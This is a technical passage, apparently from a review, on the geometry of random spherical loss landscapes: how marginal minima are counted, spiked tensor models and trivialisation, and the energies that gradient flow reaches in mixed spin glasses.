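
The threshold energy in this table is defined as in Kent-Dobias (2023), *Arrangement of nearby minima and saddles in the mixed spherical energy landscapes*. Stable minima are the most common kind of critical point at energies below the threshold, and saddles are the most common above it. Minima are most numerous slightly above the threshold, where saddles outnumber them. At an energy of −1.680, the complexity of minima is 0.0322 and that of all critical points is 0.0350, so at N = 10,000 there are nearly 10¹² saddles for every minimum.

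This mixture still has separate layers for minima, index-1 saddles and so on, because its complexity at the threshold is positive (0.0295). Auffinger and Ben Arous call such mixtures pure-like. In other mixtures, such as one where a quadratic polynomial supplies 90% of the variance and a degree-ten polynomial supplies the rest, the complexity at the threshold is negative and the layers collapse onto a single energy. Auffinger and Ben Arous found that in these mixtures the average number of minima stays exponentially large even below the lowest energy of a typical loss, where only rare draws have any minima.

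### Counting the marginal minima

Marginal minima deserve a count of their own because gradient descent and many other algorithms tend to stop at them. In a mixed loss, the count only requires that the lower edge of the semicircle sit exactly at zero. For the 3 + 4 mixture, the formulas of Auffinger and Ben Arous then give the complexity

S_marg(E) = 0.0322 − 25(E + 1.68)²,

which is positive between −1.716 and −1.644. For a general mixture, the factor 25 becomes (ν′ + ν″)/(2τ²). As the loss approaches a single degree, τ goes to zero and the parabola narrows until only the threshold energy of the pure loss is left. The range of energies at which marginal minima exist is thus a direct consequence of mixing degrees.

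This shortcut works because the spectrum has the same shape at every critical point and only its position varies. In many losses, especially those from inference problems, the spectrum at critical points is poorly understood. For these cases Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima*, devised a method that imposes marginality without knowing the spectrum in advance. It has three steps:

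1. Express the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian A as the lowest value of sᵀAs/N over vectors s of length √N. To find this minimum inside an integral, weight each s by exp(−β sᵀAs) and let β go to infinity.
2. Insert into the Kac–Rice formula the condition that this eigenvalue is zero.
3. Exclude the minima that have just one flat direction. To do so, fix the average eigenvalue at some large value and lower it until the calculated growth rate acquires an imaginary part. At that point, the edge of the continuous spectrum has reached zero.

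The third step is easiest to follow for the matrix σW + μI, whose spectrum has its lower edge at μ − 2σ. If μ is above 2σ, a zero eigenvalue requires a single eigenvalue to leave the semicircle, which has a probability exponentially small in N. If μ is below 2σ, the semicircle covers zero, and making zero the smallest eigenvalue would mean moving a finite fraction of all eigenvalues. The method cannot describe such an event and returns a complex number. The marginal case is μ = 2σ, where the lower edge is at zero.

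Kent-Dobias applied the method to mixed losses on one sphere, to losses whose variables live on several spheres, and to sums of squared random functions. These sums resemble a least-squares loss, and their values are not Gaussian. A companion paper, *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima* (Kent-Dobias, 2024), uses the counts to bound what algorithms can achieve on such sums. Kent-Dobias assumes that algorithms overwhelmingly get stuck only where marginal optima exist, so the energies at which these optima have positive complexity limit the energies algorithms can reach. The bounds do not determine which energy a particular algorithm reaches.

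### How minima are arranged around one another

Subag showed by counting pairs that two typical minima of the pure loss are perpendicular, but this leaves open what surrounds a given minimum. In the 2023 paper, Kent-Dobias fixed a reference point of given energy and curvature in the 3 + 4 loss and calculated the typical number of other critical points at each overlap with it. The reference point is typical in Ros's sense, meaning that it belongs to the kind that vastly outnumbers the others.

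No other critical point lies within a certain distance of a stable minimum, and the nearest ones beyond that distance are saddles. Being close to the minimum adds a low-rank term to a critical point's Hessian, which can push one eigenvalue out of the bulk of the spectrum, as in the BBP transition. At the nearest critical points, this eigenvalue is negative, and its eigenvector has a nonzero overlap with the direction toward the minimum.

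The surroundings of a marginal minimum depend on its energy:

- Below the threshold, it is isolated too. Its nearest neighbours are saddles at a finite distance, with higher energy.
- Above the threshold, other critical points lie arbitrarily close to it. All the closest ones are saddles of higher energy with a finite fraction of downhill directions, and the other marginal minima are at a finite distance.
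- At the threshold, the arbitrarily close neighbours also include stable and marginal minima, some of them at the same energy.

Even where close neighbours exist, they become scarcer nearer the reference point. Above the threshold, their complexity at overlap q with the reference is proportional to (E − E_th)(1 − q)² when q is near 1. At the threshold this term vanishes, and the complexity grows like (1 − q)³.

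Physicists had pictured marginal minima as one nearly connected surface on which a descending system could drift between minima over low barriers. In the 3 + 4 loss, this picture holds only at the threshold energy. At any other energy, barriers whose height is proportional to N separate typical marginal minima. The picture fits the pure loss better because all its marginal minima are at the threshold. Kent-Dobias quotes an older estimate that the saddles between these minima are only about N^(1/3) higher in total loss, or about 10 at N = 1,000.

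The calculation for the mixture assumes that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap, which is well motivated for this loss but unproved. It also describes only typical marginal minima. Atypical ones, exponentially fewer but still exponentially many, might lie closer together, and Kent-Dobias leaves them to a different kind of calculation. For the pure loss, Pacco has extended the count from pairs of critical points to triples, which can show whether the neighbours of a deep minimum cluster among themselves.

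Kent-Dobias did the calculation partly to find out what distinguishes the marginal minima that attract gradient descent from those that do not. The neighbourhoods change character at the threshold energy, but descent in the 3 + 4 loss generally ends at other energies, where Kent-Dobias found nothing unusual about the neighbourhoods.

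## How a hidden signal changes the number and position of minima

A loss made only of noise has no preferred direction, so nearly all its minima lie close to the equator of any vector we pick in advance. A signal lowers the loss around one hidden vector. It may also remove the minima near that vector's equator, depending on how quickly its influence fades there.

### The spiked tensor model

Most of the exact results come from the spiked tensor model, also known as tensor PCA, which Emile Richard and Andrea Montanari introduced in 2014. The data are an array Y with k indices, each running from 1 to N, where k is at least 3. If u = v/√N is the hidden vector scaled to length 1, the entries are

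Y(i₁,…,i_k) = λ u(i₁) ⋯ u(i_k) + Gaussian noise of order 1/√N,

and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. To estimate u by maximum likelihood, we look for the unit vector w whose array λ w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_k) is closest to Y in the sum of squares. All these arrays have the same length, so the closest one has the largest inner product with Y. Finding it amounts to minimising, over x = √N w, the loss

L(x) = −λN m^k + H(x)/√2,

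where m is the overlap of x with the signal and H is the pure noise loss of degree k. The letter k replaces the p of the pure-noise formulas, and p returns below for losses whose noise and signal have different degrees.

This section uses the units of *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* (Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues, 2018), which introduce the factor 1/√2. Energies here are those of the pure-noise sections divided by √2, so for k = 3 the threshold energy is −1.155 and the lowest energy of the noise is −1.172. Signal strengths from other works are also given in these units.

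### How the signal enters the count

The signal contributes −λm^k to the energy at overlap m. Differentiating this term once and twice along the sphere gives two changes to the Kac–Rice calculation:

- The gradient acquires a tilt. Its average is no longer zero but has length kλm^(k−1)√(1 − m²), and for positive m the loss slopes down towards the signal.
- The Hessian acquires a rank-one term, −k(k−1)λm^(k−2)(1 − m²) wwᵀ, where w is now the unit vector that points along the sphere towards the signal.

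With both changes included, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the average number of critical points at overlap m and energy E grows at the rate

S(m, E) = ½(1 + log(k−1)) + ½ log(1 − m²) − kλ²m^(2k−2)(1 − m²) − (E + λm^k)² + Ω(E√(2k/(k−1))),

where Ω is the same average logarithm over the semicircle as before. The second term reflects the shrinking area of the sphere away from the equator. The third is the price of the tilt, because at a critical point the noise has to cancel it exactly. For k = 3 and λ = 3, this price is 0.003 at overlap 0.1 and 0.20 at overlap 0.3. The fourth term measures how unlikely it is that the noise supplies the part of the energy that the signal does not.

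The rank-one term is missing from this formula because it moves only one eigenvalue out of N, which cannot change the determinant on the exponential scale. It does affect whether a critical point is a minimum. Dividing the Hessian by √(k(k−1)/2) turns it into

W + tI − θwwᵀ, with t = −E√(2k/(k−1)) and θ = √(2k(k−1)) λm^(k−2)(1 − m²).

By the BBP rule, the smallest eigenvalue is t − 2 if θ is at most 1, and t − θ − 1/θ if θ is larger. A typical critical point with θ > 1 and t < θ + 1/θ therefore has one downhill direction, and that direction points partly towards the signal. A small fraction of the critical points escape this fate because the noise holds the eigenvalue back. The probability decays exponentially with N, at the rate

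L(θ, t) = ½ ∫ [θ − ½(y + √(y² − 4))] dy, with y running from t to θ + 1/θ.

Ben Arous and colleagues obtain the complexity of minima by subtracting L from S. Below the threshold energy, t = 2, the semicircle itself extends to negative values, so there are no minima to count.

### One good minimum among many

At the first critical strength a minimum near the signal appears. Ben Arous and colleagues give this strength as

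λ_c = √( (k−1)^(k−1) / (2k (k−2)^(k−2)) ),

which is 0.816 for k = 3 and 0.919 for k = 4. From λ_c onwards the complexity is exactly zero at one isolated point away from the equator, where the overlap is the larger solution of m^(2k−4)(1 − m²) = 1/(2kλ²). It is negative in the surroundings of that point. The following values for k = 3 come from these formulas. The last column gives the largest overlap at which the average number of uninformative minima is still exponentially large.

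| λ | Overlap of the good minimum | Energy of the good minimum | Uninformative minima reach overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | none | none | 0.30 |
| 0.816 | 0.71 | −1.155 | 0.71 |
| 0.853 | 0.80 | −1.172 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | −1.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −3.08 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −10.0 | 0.04 |

Below λ_c, all minima lie in a single band around the equator, and a stronger signal widens the band. Far fewer minima lie far from the equator than on it. At λ_c, the complexity of the minima is only about 0.001 at overlap 0.4, against 0.0132 on the equator. As the signal grows past λ_c, the good minimum separates from the outer edge of the band, and the band contracts.

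The good minimum first appears at the threshold energy, −1.155, above the deepest minima on the equator, which lie at −1.172. Its energy falls below theirs at signal strength λ = 0.853. Between the strength at which it appears and 0.853, even an algorithm that always found the global minimum would return a vector with no overlap with the signal. Above 0.853, the global minimum has an overlap of at least 0.80.

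Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane (2018), in *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA*, proved this sequence without counting critical points. They calculated the lowest energy as a function of the overlap m. Above λ_c this curve has a second dip at the overlap in the table, so a typical loss has a minimum there. The dip becomes the lowest point of the curve at the second threshold, so the overlap of the global minimum jumps from zero to a positive value. For a noisy matrix, where k = 2, this overlap rises continuously from zero. They also proved that above the second threshold no estimator, however slow to compute, achieves a larger overlap than maximum likelihood. For even k of at least 6, they showed that no statistical test can reliably distinguish Y from pure noise below the second threshold.

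These thresholds concern the lowest minimum. The uninformative minima, however, are most numerous at overlap zero and energy −1.155 at every λ in the table. Their complexity there is 0.0132, the same as for the loss without a signal.

### Why the band at the equator survives

For k ≥ 3, the tilt contains the factor m^(k−1) and the rank-one term contains the factor m^(k−2), so both vanish on the equator, where m = 0. Critical points there remain critical points at any fixed λ, with the same energy and Hessian, so raising λ from 3 to 10, for example, removes none of the minima among them.

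Away from the equator, the signal eliminates minima by making them unstable. The rank-one term can create a downhill direction only if θ exceeds 1, which happens at an overlap of order λ^(−1/(k−2)). Ben Arous and colleagues found that the band of local minima has this width. The tilt alone would leave a wider band, of order λ^(−1/(k−1)), and critical points of all kinds extend that far. For k = 3 and λ = 3, on the side of the sphere that faces the signal, critical points are exponentially numerous up to overlap 0.34 and minima only up to 0.14. Between these overlaps, nearly all critical points have a downhill direction towards the signal.

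A random start has an overlap of only order 1/√N, so it almost always falls inside this band. It can fall outside only if the band shrinks to that size, which requires a λ of order N^((k−2)/2). Richard and Montanari argued heuristically that a simple iterative method succeeds at this scale, and later work proved it.

### What the typical count adds

All the complexities above are annealed, meaning they are computed from the average number of critical points. Ros and colleagues showed that with a signal this average can exceed the typical number. In their formula for groups of n critical points at the same overlap with the signal, the noise is more likely to cancel the tilt at all n points than it would be if the cancellations were independent, because a single fluctuation can cancel it at several nearby points. The rare draws with such a fluctuation have many critical points at that overlap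 and raise the average.

For k = 3 at λ_c, the annealed complexity at overlap 0.5 and the threshold energy is 0.0009, while the formula of Ros and colleagues gives a quenched complexity of about 0.00003. At N = 10,000, these values correspond to thousands of critical points on average but one or two in a typical loss. A typical loss therefore has far fewer critical points in the outer part of the band at λ_c than the average.

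The two counts agree at the points that matter most for the regimes above, the equator and the good minimum. They agree on the equator because there is no tilt to cancel there, and *Passed & Spurious* (2019), a study of a loss that combines a noisy matrix with a noisy tensor, relies on this agreement to justify using the average. At the good minimum both complexities are zero. Ros and colleagues calculate that the typical overlap between two critical points near the signal rises to 1 as λ approaches λ_c, so all these points merge into one. The loss around the good minimum is smooth from the moment it appears, so the average count gives the correct λ_c even though it is wrong just below λ_c.

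Ros and colleagues also corrected an older method. Physicists had long estimated the number of minima from the replica calculation of the free energy, without using the Kac–Rice formula. In models with a signal, this method misses some minima, including those whose Hessian has a single flat direction. The signal is about to make these minima unstable.

### Trivialisation

Trivialisation is the disappearance of all spurious minima once the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. The name comes from work by Yan Fyodorov and Pierre Le Doussal. *The high-d landscapes paradigm* (2022), a review, defines the transition through the complexity of critical points, which is positive below the transition and zero above it. Optimisation should be hard below the transition and easy above it, though gradient descent can succeed while some spurious minima remain.

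When the dimension N is finite, the change is gradual. *Topology trivialization and large deviations for the minimum* (2013) studies a random quadratic loss on the sphere, which has 2N critical points, and adds a random linear term of relative strength σ/J. The number of critical points stays proportional to N while σ/J is of order N^(−1/2), and falls to a number that does not grow with N when σ/J is of order N^(−1/6). At N = 10,000, these two scales are 0.01 and about 0.22.

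Whether a signal can trivialise the loss at a fixed strength depends on its degree. Ros and colleagues compared losses with noise of degree p and a signal term −λN m^k. With cubic noise (p = 3), three values of k give three outcomes:

- **k = 1.** The tilt acts on the equator too. The whole band of minima moves towards the signal as λ grows, and it contracts to a single minimum at λ = 1.22.
- **k = 2.** The tilt vanishes on the equator but the rank-one term does not, so the equatorial minima stay in place until they become unstable. The loss ends up with two minima, one on each side of the equator.
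- **k = 3.** Both terms vanish on the equator, and the minima there survive at every fixed λ.

The numbers for k = 2 follow from the BBP rule. On the equator, θ = 1.155λ. The marginal minima at the threshold energy have t = 2, so they become unstable as soon as an isolated eigenvalue appears, at λ = 0.87. The deepest minima have t = 2.03 and remain stable up to θ = 1.19, or λ = 1.03. Ros and colleagues find the same value for the end of the equatorial band, although their calculation describes the typical critical points at each energy and might miss rarer ones that remain stable at larger λ. A quadratic part of the signal can therefore destabilise the minima on the equator, which a purely cubic signal cannot do. The same mechanism trivialises the spiked matrix-tensor model. Losses built from data can also trivialise, at a finite number of samples per parameter.

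The good minimum sometimes appears alongside many others. With noise of degree 4 and a signal of degree 3, the deepest minimum jumps away from the equator at λ = 0.75, but exponentially many other minima lie at similar overlaps up to λ = 1. Descent from a start near the signal could then end in one of these, which carry some information about v but are not the best estimate. This intermediate regime does not exist in the spiked tensor model, where the two degrees are equal.

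### How many minima remain

As Pacco points out, a complexity of zero is compatible with two critical points remaining near the signal or with a number that grows like a power of N. *Sharp complexity asymptotics and topological trivialization for the (p,k) spiked tensor model* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Li, 2021) settles this for the deep minima, those with energies near the lowest. If the signal is strong enough, their average number converges to a constant as N grows, and this constant tends to 1 as λ goes to infinity.

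The proof uses the signed count, in which critical points of even and odd index cancel. Without the absolute value, the average determinant has an exact expression in Hermite polynomials, even with the rank-one term. Among the deepest critical points, saddles are exponentially rarer than minima, so the signed and unsigned counts agree to leading order.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Li also proved that, for all λ above what they call the trivialisation threshold, the lowest energy in the units used here is −λm^k − √(p(1 − m²)/2), where m is the overlap of the good minimum. For p = k = 3 the threshold is 0.853, the signal strength at which the good minimum becomes the deepest. "Trivialisation" refers only to the bottom of the loss, since for k ≥ 3 the equatorial minima still exist at higher energies.

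A stronger form of trivialisation also restricts the points that are almost critical. *Strong Topological Trivialization of Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses* (2023) studies losses whose variables live on r separate spheres. In the trivial phase there are 2^r critical points. At each of them the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature stays bounded as N grows, and every point with a small gradient lies close to one of them, so descent cannot stall on a plateau far from a critical point. Where the annealed complexity is positive, this strong form fails in typical losses. The boundary obtained from the average count therefore also applies to single draws, even where the average overstates the number of critical points.

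### Several signals

Piccolo (2026), in *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals*, extended the average count to losses with several orthogonal hidden vectors, each with its own strength. The Hessian then has a term of higher rank, and the hard part is calculating the probability that none of the eigenvalues this term pushes out of the bulk is negative.

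With two signals of degree 3 and cubic noise, critical points near one signal appear when the strength of that signal reaches 0.816, as they would if it were alone. A further group, with large overlaps with both signals, appears when

1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂² ≤ 1.5.

When the signals are equally strong, this means λ ≥ 1.155. The points in this group satisfy λ₁m₁ = λ₂m₂, so they lie closer to the weaker signal. For example, with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 2, the overlaps are m₁ = 0.54 and m₂ = 0.80.

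Piccolo's numerical evaluation of the count for minima shows minima near one signal or the other but no group between them, which suggests that the critical points between the signals are saddles. The noiseless case supports this. Without noise, the loss along the arc from one signal to the other has a ridge between two valleys, and the ridge is nearer to the shallower valley. As with a single signal, a band of uninformative minima remains near the equator of both signals.

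This loss simplifies the problem of recovering several vectors from one noisy tensor. The likelihood for that problem depends on a set of orthogonal vectors at once, and its Hessian consists of large random blocks that depend on one another. Piccolo leaves counting the minima of that likelihood to future work.

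## Which minima gradient descent reaches in a loss made only of noise

A loss made only of noise contains no signal to learn, so runs of gradient descent can differ only in the final energy they reach. That energy still matters for learning because a random start lies near the equator, where a signal of degree three or more barely changes the loss. Descent therefore begins as it would in pure noise.

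### Equations for two times

As before, Nν(q) is the covariance of the losses at two points with overlap q, and ν(q) = q^p for the pure p-spin loss. Gradient flow on the sphere follows

dx/dt = −∇H(x) − μ(t) x,

where the number μ(t) cancels the outward part of the gradient and keeps x at radius √N. These are N coupled equations with random coefficients. If N goes to infinity while the time stays fixed, two functions are enough to describe the flow:

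- The correlation C(t,t′) = x(t)·x(t′)/N is the overlap between the positions at two times.
- The response R(t,t′) is the change in a coordinate at time t per unit of a small extra push on it at the earlier time t′.

To see why, follow a single coordinate x_i. The other coordinates exert a force on it that has two parts. One part would be there even if x_i had stayed at zero. It is a random Gaussian force F_i, and its values at times t and s have covariance ν′(C(t,s)). The other part is a delayed reaction: x_i has slightly displaced the other coordinates in the past, and these displacements now act back on it. The result is

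dx_i/dt = −μ(t) x_i(t) + ∫₀ᵗ ν″(C(t,s)) R(t,s) x_i(s) ds + F_i(t).

The integral pulls x_i towards its earlier values, so it works like friction with a memory. Bonnaire and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for a loss built from data. Multiplying by x_i(t′) and averaging gives an equation for C, and differentiating with respect to a small push gives one for R:

∂C(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t) C(t,t′) + ∫₀ᵗ ν″(C(t,s)) R(t,s) C(s,t′) ds + ∫₀^t′ ν′(C(t,s)) R(t′,s) ds,

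∂R(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t) R(t,t′) + ∫_t′^t ν″(C(t,s)) R(t,s) R(s,t′) ds.

The condition C(t,t) = 1 determines μ(t). The random coefficients no longer appear, and the equations depend on the loss only through ν. Once we know C and R, the energy is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ ν′(C(t,s)) R(t,s) ds.

At the start C and R both equal 1, so the energy falls at the rate ν′(1), which is 3 for a random cubic. As expected, this rate equals the average squared gradient per coordinate at a random point.

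Gradient flow on the quadratic loss −½xᵀWx is simpler to solve. Bonnaire and colleagues expand x in the eigenvectors of W. Each component grows exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, apart from a common factor that keeps the length of x fixed, so the components with the largest eigenvalues dominate. Averaging over the semicircle law gives E(t) ≈ −1 + 3/(8t) at long times. The lowest energy is −1, so the flow gets within 0.004 of it by time 100.

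### Descent to the threshold

For p ≥ 3 the flow does not approach the lowest energy. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found the long-time solution for the pure p-spin loss in 1993. In their solution the flow never settles, but it moves more and more slowly. The time it needs to lose most of its correlation with its position at time t′ grows with t′, a behaviour that physicists call aging. Cugliandolo and Kurchan assumed that the flow eventually forgets its position at any fixed earlier time. They found that the response in the slow regime is proportional to the change in correlation,

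R(t,t′) = X ∂C(t,t′)/∂t′,

with a constant X = (p − 2)/√(p(p − 1)), or 0.408 for p = 3. In thermal equilibrium X would be the inverse of the temperature, so physicists call 1/X an effective temperature, even though this flow contains no thermal noise.

The solution also requires μ(t) to approach 2√ν″(1), the value at which the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum is zero. In a pure loss μ = −pE, so the energy must approach the threshold energy E_th, which is −1.633 for p = 3. The flow therefore reaches none of the deeper minima in a time independent of N.

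Checking this numerically takes a lot of computation, because the equations involve the entire history of the flow. On a uniform time grid, the amount of computation grows like the cube of the final time, and early studies stopped at times of about 1,000. *DYNAMITE* (Lang, Citro and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that uses a fine grid only where C and R vary quickly, discards redundant parts of the history, and reaches times of about 10⁷. For p = 3, the excess energy E(t) − E_th shrinks like t^(−2/3), so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as long.

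Lang and colleagues explain this exponent with a heuristic argument. At a critical point with a small excess energy ε above the threshold, the semicircle extends below zero by an amount proportional to ε, so the share of downhill directions is proportional to ε^(3/2). If the time t needed for further progress is inversely proportional to this share, then t grows like ε^(−3/2), and ε shrinks like t^(−2/3). The argument would give the same exponent for a quadratic loss, where the exact solution decays like 1/t, so the numerical solution is stronger evidence for the exponent.

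### How small the deep basins are

Physicists usually explain this geometrically. Above the threshold the flow always has a way down, but near the threshold the downhill directions run out. A random start misses the basins of the deeper minima because those basins fill so little of the sphere.

In the pure loss, a random point drawn from thermal equilibrium below a certain temperature T_MCT lies inside a deep basin, and gradient flow from there ends below the threshold. But as Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) point out in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, nobody can generate such a point in a time that does not grow with N.

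Mathematicians have since proved much of this picture. In *Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations for dynamics of Spin-Glasses*, Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet rigorously derived the two-time equations for a "soft" version of the model, in which x can move slightly off the sphere. Proving what the solutions do at long times is harder, so Sellke (2023) worked with the loss instead of the equations in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*.

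Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with added random noise, whose strength depends on a temperature. Sellke proved that at low temperature it comes within any chosen distance of the threshold energy in a time that does not depend on N. It then stays below the threshold plus that distance for a time exponential in N, except with exponentially small probability. This holds from every starting point, even one chosen with full knowledge of the loss.

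The proof has two cases. Where the gradient is large, it outweighs the noise and the energy falls. Near a critical point above the threshold, the noise pushes x into the downhill directions. Sellke approximates the loss there by a quadratic function and shows that the resulting drop in energy is larger than the approximation error.

Sellke used a theorem he had proved with Brice Huang to show that the dynamics does not pass the threshold. The theorem applies to Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the coefficients J. For a pure loss, such an algorithm has an exponentially small probability of getting a fixed distance below the threshold energy. Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics are Lipschitz algorithms when they run for a time that does not grow with N.

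There is a proof that gradient flow without noise does not pass the threshold in a fixed time, but no proof that it reaches the threshold. Sellke could not prove that it does because Langevin dynamics over a time T corresponds to gradient flow over a time T divided by the temperature, which grows without limit as the temperature goes to zero.

The theorem about Lipschitz algorithms makes the basin argument precise. The starting point is uniform on the sphere and independent of the loss, so the probability that the flow goes below the threshold within a fixed time equals the fraction of the sphere from which it does so, averaged over losses. By the theorem, this fraction is exponentially small in N. This does not bound the size of the basins, because a basin includes every point from which the flow ends at a given minimum, however long that takes.

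*Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (Sellke, 2025) extends the limit to stable algorithms, whose output changes little on average when the loss changes slightly. These include every algorithm whose output coordinates are polynomials of bounded degree in the coefficients J. The proof uses a special property of the pure loss: any near-critical point below the threshold is a well, with at most a bounded number of downhill directions. If a stable algorithm could find such wells, we could start from a well of one random loss and track it while gradually deforming that loss into another. Sellke shows that this procedure can be turned into a Lipschitz algorithm, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

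Polynomials of bounded degree are a limited class. Researchers often treat polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for algorithms that run in time about exp(D), so ruling out all algorithms faster than exponential would require results for degrees that grow almost as fast as N. For such degrees, existing proofs show only the weaker result that the algorithms miss the lowest energy.

### How long noise takes to cross a barrier

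Noise can in principle carry x over a barrier between minima, but the height of the barriers between deep minima is proportional to N. The standard measure of how long the crossing takes is the relaxation time, the longest time over which Langevin dynamics still depends on its starting point. Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2019 that this time grows exponentially with N at low temperature.

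Badiei Khuzani used this to derive explicit lower bounds on the relaxation time for losses that contain only even degrees of at least 4. In the limit of large N, followed by low temperature, the logarithm of the relaxation time is at least about β(E₁ − E₀)N, where β is the inverse temperature and (E₁ − E₀)N is the minimum barrier height. For p = 4 this is 0.011βN, which at N = 1,000 and β = 10 gives a lower bound of order e¹¹⁰, or 10⁴⁸, on the relaxation time.

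A refined bound sums the contributions of all saddles with one downhill direction, weighted by their number and curvature, because a crossing can go through any of them. Badiei Khuzani also simulated Langevin dynamics at p = 4 and found an effective barrier that grows with N. There is no matching upper bound, so the true crossing time could be much longer.

The relaxation time measures the slowest change anywhere on the sphere, such as a move between the deepest minima. It doesn't measure how long noisy descent takes to get from the threshold down to a deep minimum.

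### Starts that reach below the threshold

In a pure loss, all marginal minima have the same energy, so a gradient flow that approaches them has only one possible final energy. In a mixed loss, marginal minima cover a range of energies, so the final energy can depend on where the flow starts.

Folena and colleagues demonstrated this for the equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4. They drew the start from thermal equilibrium at temperature T and then switched to gradient flow without noise, integrating the two-time equations up to time 2,500. An equilibrium start has a lower energy than a random one, and it costs only a fixed amount of time to prepare as long as T is above T_MCT, here 0.805. The outcome depended on T:

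| Starting temperature | Result of the descent |
|---|---|
| Above about 1 | The energy approaches the threshold, −71/42 ≈ −1.690, and the flow forgets its start |
| From T_MCT to about 0.91 | The energy falls below the threshold, and the flow seems to keep some memory of its start |
| Below about 0.798 | The flow quickly reaches a stable minimum near its start |

The upper limit of 0.91 comes from an approximate solution, and Folena and colleagues leave open whether the onset is sharp or gradual. Between 0.798 and 0.805 the flow still ends below the threshold, but no fixed-time preparation reaches these temperatures. In the same experiment on a pure cubic loss, the flow ends at the threshold energy from every starting temperature above T_MCT.

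Down to 0.798, the flow in the mixture still approaches marginal minima. The value of μ(t) tends to 6, which puts the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum at zero, even when the energy is below the threshold. So descent still ends at marginal minima, but not necessarily at the threshold energy.

The number of minima is also a poor predictor of which ones gradient descent reaches. Minima are most numerous slightly above the threshold, but the flow passes that level without stopping. Folena and colleagues also counted the minima at a given overlap with the starting point and looked for the energy at which marginal minima dominate. This energy changed in the right direction with T, but the minima found there did not match the ones the flow approached.

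These results concern the limit of large N. A follow-up, *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020), compares them with simulations at finite N. Sellke cites simulations by the same group as evidence that the final energy depends on the starting temperature.

### The final energy from a random start

Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, calculated the final energy from a random start for mixtures of two degrees,

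ν(q) = w q^p + (1 − w) q^s, with s > p.

The weight w is the share of the variance that the lower degree contributes. Their main change to the solution of Cugliandolo and Kurchan is that X may depend on the correlation, so the slow part of the flow can have several effective temperatures, or a continuous range of them. The final energy is

E_∞ = −ν′(1)/√ν″(1) − ∫₀¹ ν′(c) X(c) dc.

The first term comes from pairs of times close together and the second from the slow regime.

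Lang and colleagues compare it with the algorithmic energy bound,

E_alg = −∫₀¹ √ν″(c) dc.

A method by Eliran Subag shows where this integral comes from. It starts at the centre of the sphere and takes many small steps outwards, each perpendicular to the current position and along a direction of most negative curvature. At squared radius cN, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about −2√ν″(c). A step that increases the squared radius by N dc therefore changes the loss by ½ · N dc · (−2√ν″(c)) = −N√ν″(c) dc. Summing these changes from the centre to the sphere gives N·E_alg.

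Huang and Sellke proved that no Lipschitz algorithm does better when all the degrees are even. Lang and colleagues call the extension to other mixtures a conjecture, but Sellke says that he and Huang gave a proof that allows odd degrees in a later paper.

For the random cubic, both formulas can be checked by hand. Here ν′(1) = 3, ν″(1) = 6 and X = 1/√6, so

E_∞ = −3/√6 − 1/√6 = −4/√6 = −1.633,

E_alg = −√6 ∫₀¹ √c dc = −(2/3)√6 = −1.633.

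Both equal the threshold energy. In a mixture with a single effective temperature, the condition that makes the Hessian marginal also gives X = √ν″(1)/ν′(1) − 1/√ν″(1). For the equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4 this is 0.524, so the final energy is −1.167 − 0.524 = −1.690, in agreement with Folena and colleagues. The bound for this mixture is −1.700, so gradient flow from a random start stops slightly above it.

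### Which mixtures meet the bound

The single-temperature formula cannot be right for every mixture. With degrees 2 and 9 and w = 0.9, it gives an energy of −1.678, far below the bound of −1.591. Lang and colleagues found that the single-temperature solution becomes unstable before this happens. For p = 2 and s > 3, there are three regimes:

- If w is below s/(3(s − 2)), there is one effective temperature.
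- At larger w, a continuous range of effective temperatures appears at low correlations, while X stays constant at high ones.
- If w is at least s²(s − 1)/((s − 2)(s² + s + 6)), the range is continuous at all correlations.

For s = 9 the boundaries are w = 0.429 and w = 0.964. Only above the second boundary does gradient flow meet the bound. There,

X(c) = ν‴(c)/(2ν″(c)^(3/2)),

which is the derivative of −1/√ν″(c). Integrating by parts in the formula for E_∞ cancels the first term and leaves exactly −∫₀¹ √ν″(c) dc.

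When both degrees are at least 3, gradient flow stays strictly above the bound for every w between 0 and 1. Because ν″(0) = 0, the continuous formula for X(c) diverges at c = 0 and decreases from there. X(c) must not decrease as c increases, so the formula cannot hold at low correlations. With p = 3 and s below 10, there is a single effective temperature at every w. Above s = 10, the solution can have two temperatures or combine discrete and continuous ones, but gradient flow still stays above the bound. With degrees 3 and 15, for example, a second temperature appears at w = 0.752, and the solution returns to a single one above w = 0.996.

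The formulas give these energies for a few cases:

| Degrees | Weight w of the lower degree | Final energy of gradient flow | Algorithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | – | −1.6330 | −1.6330 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | −1.6905 | −1.6995 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −1.5500 | −1.5556 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.9 | −1.5899 | −1.5906 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.95 | −1.4479 | −1.4479 |

The gaps are small, at most 0.009 in these examples, and they limit how much a better start can help. The bound covers algorithms that prepare an equilibrium start above T_MCT and then descend for a fixed time, so in the mixture of degrees 3 and 4 such a start should gain no more than 0.009 over a random one.

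### Assumptions and tests

The calculation of Lang and colleagues is not a proof. It relies on three assumptions:

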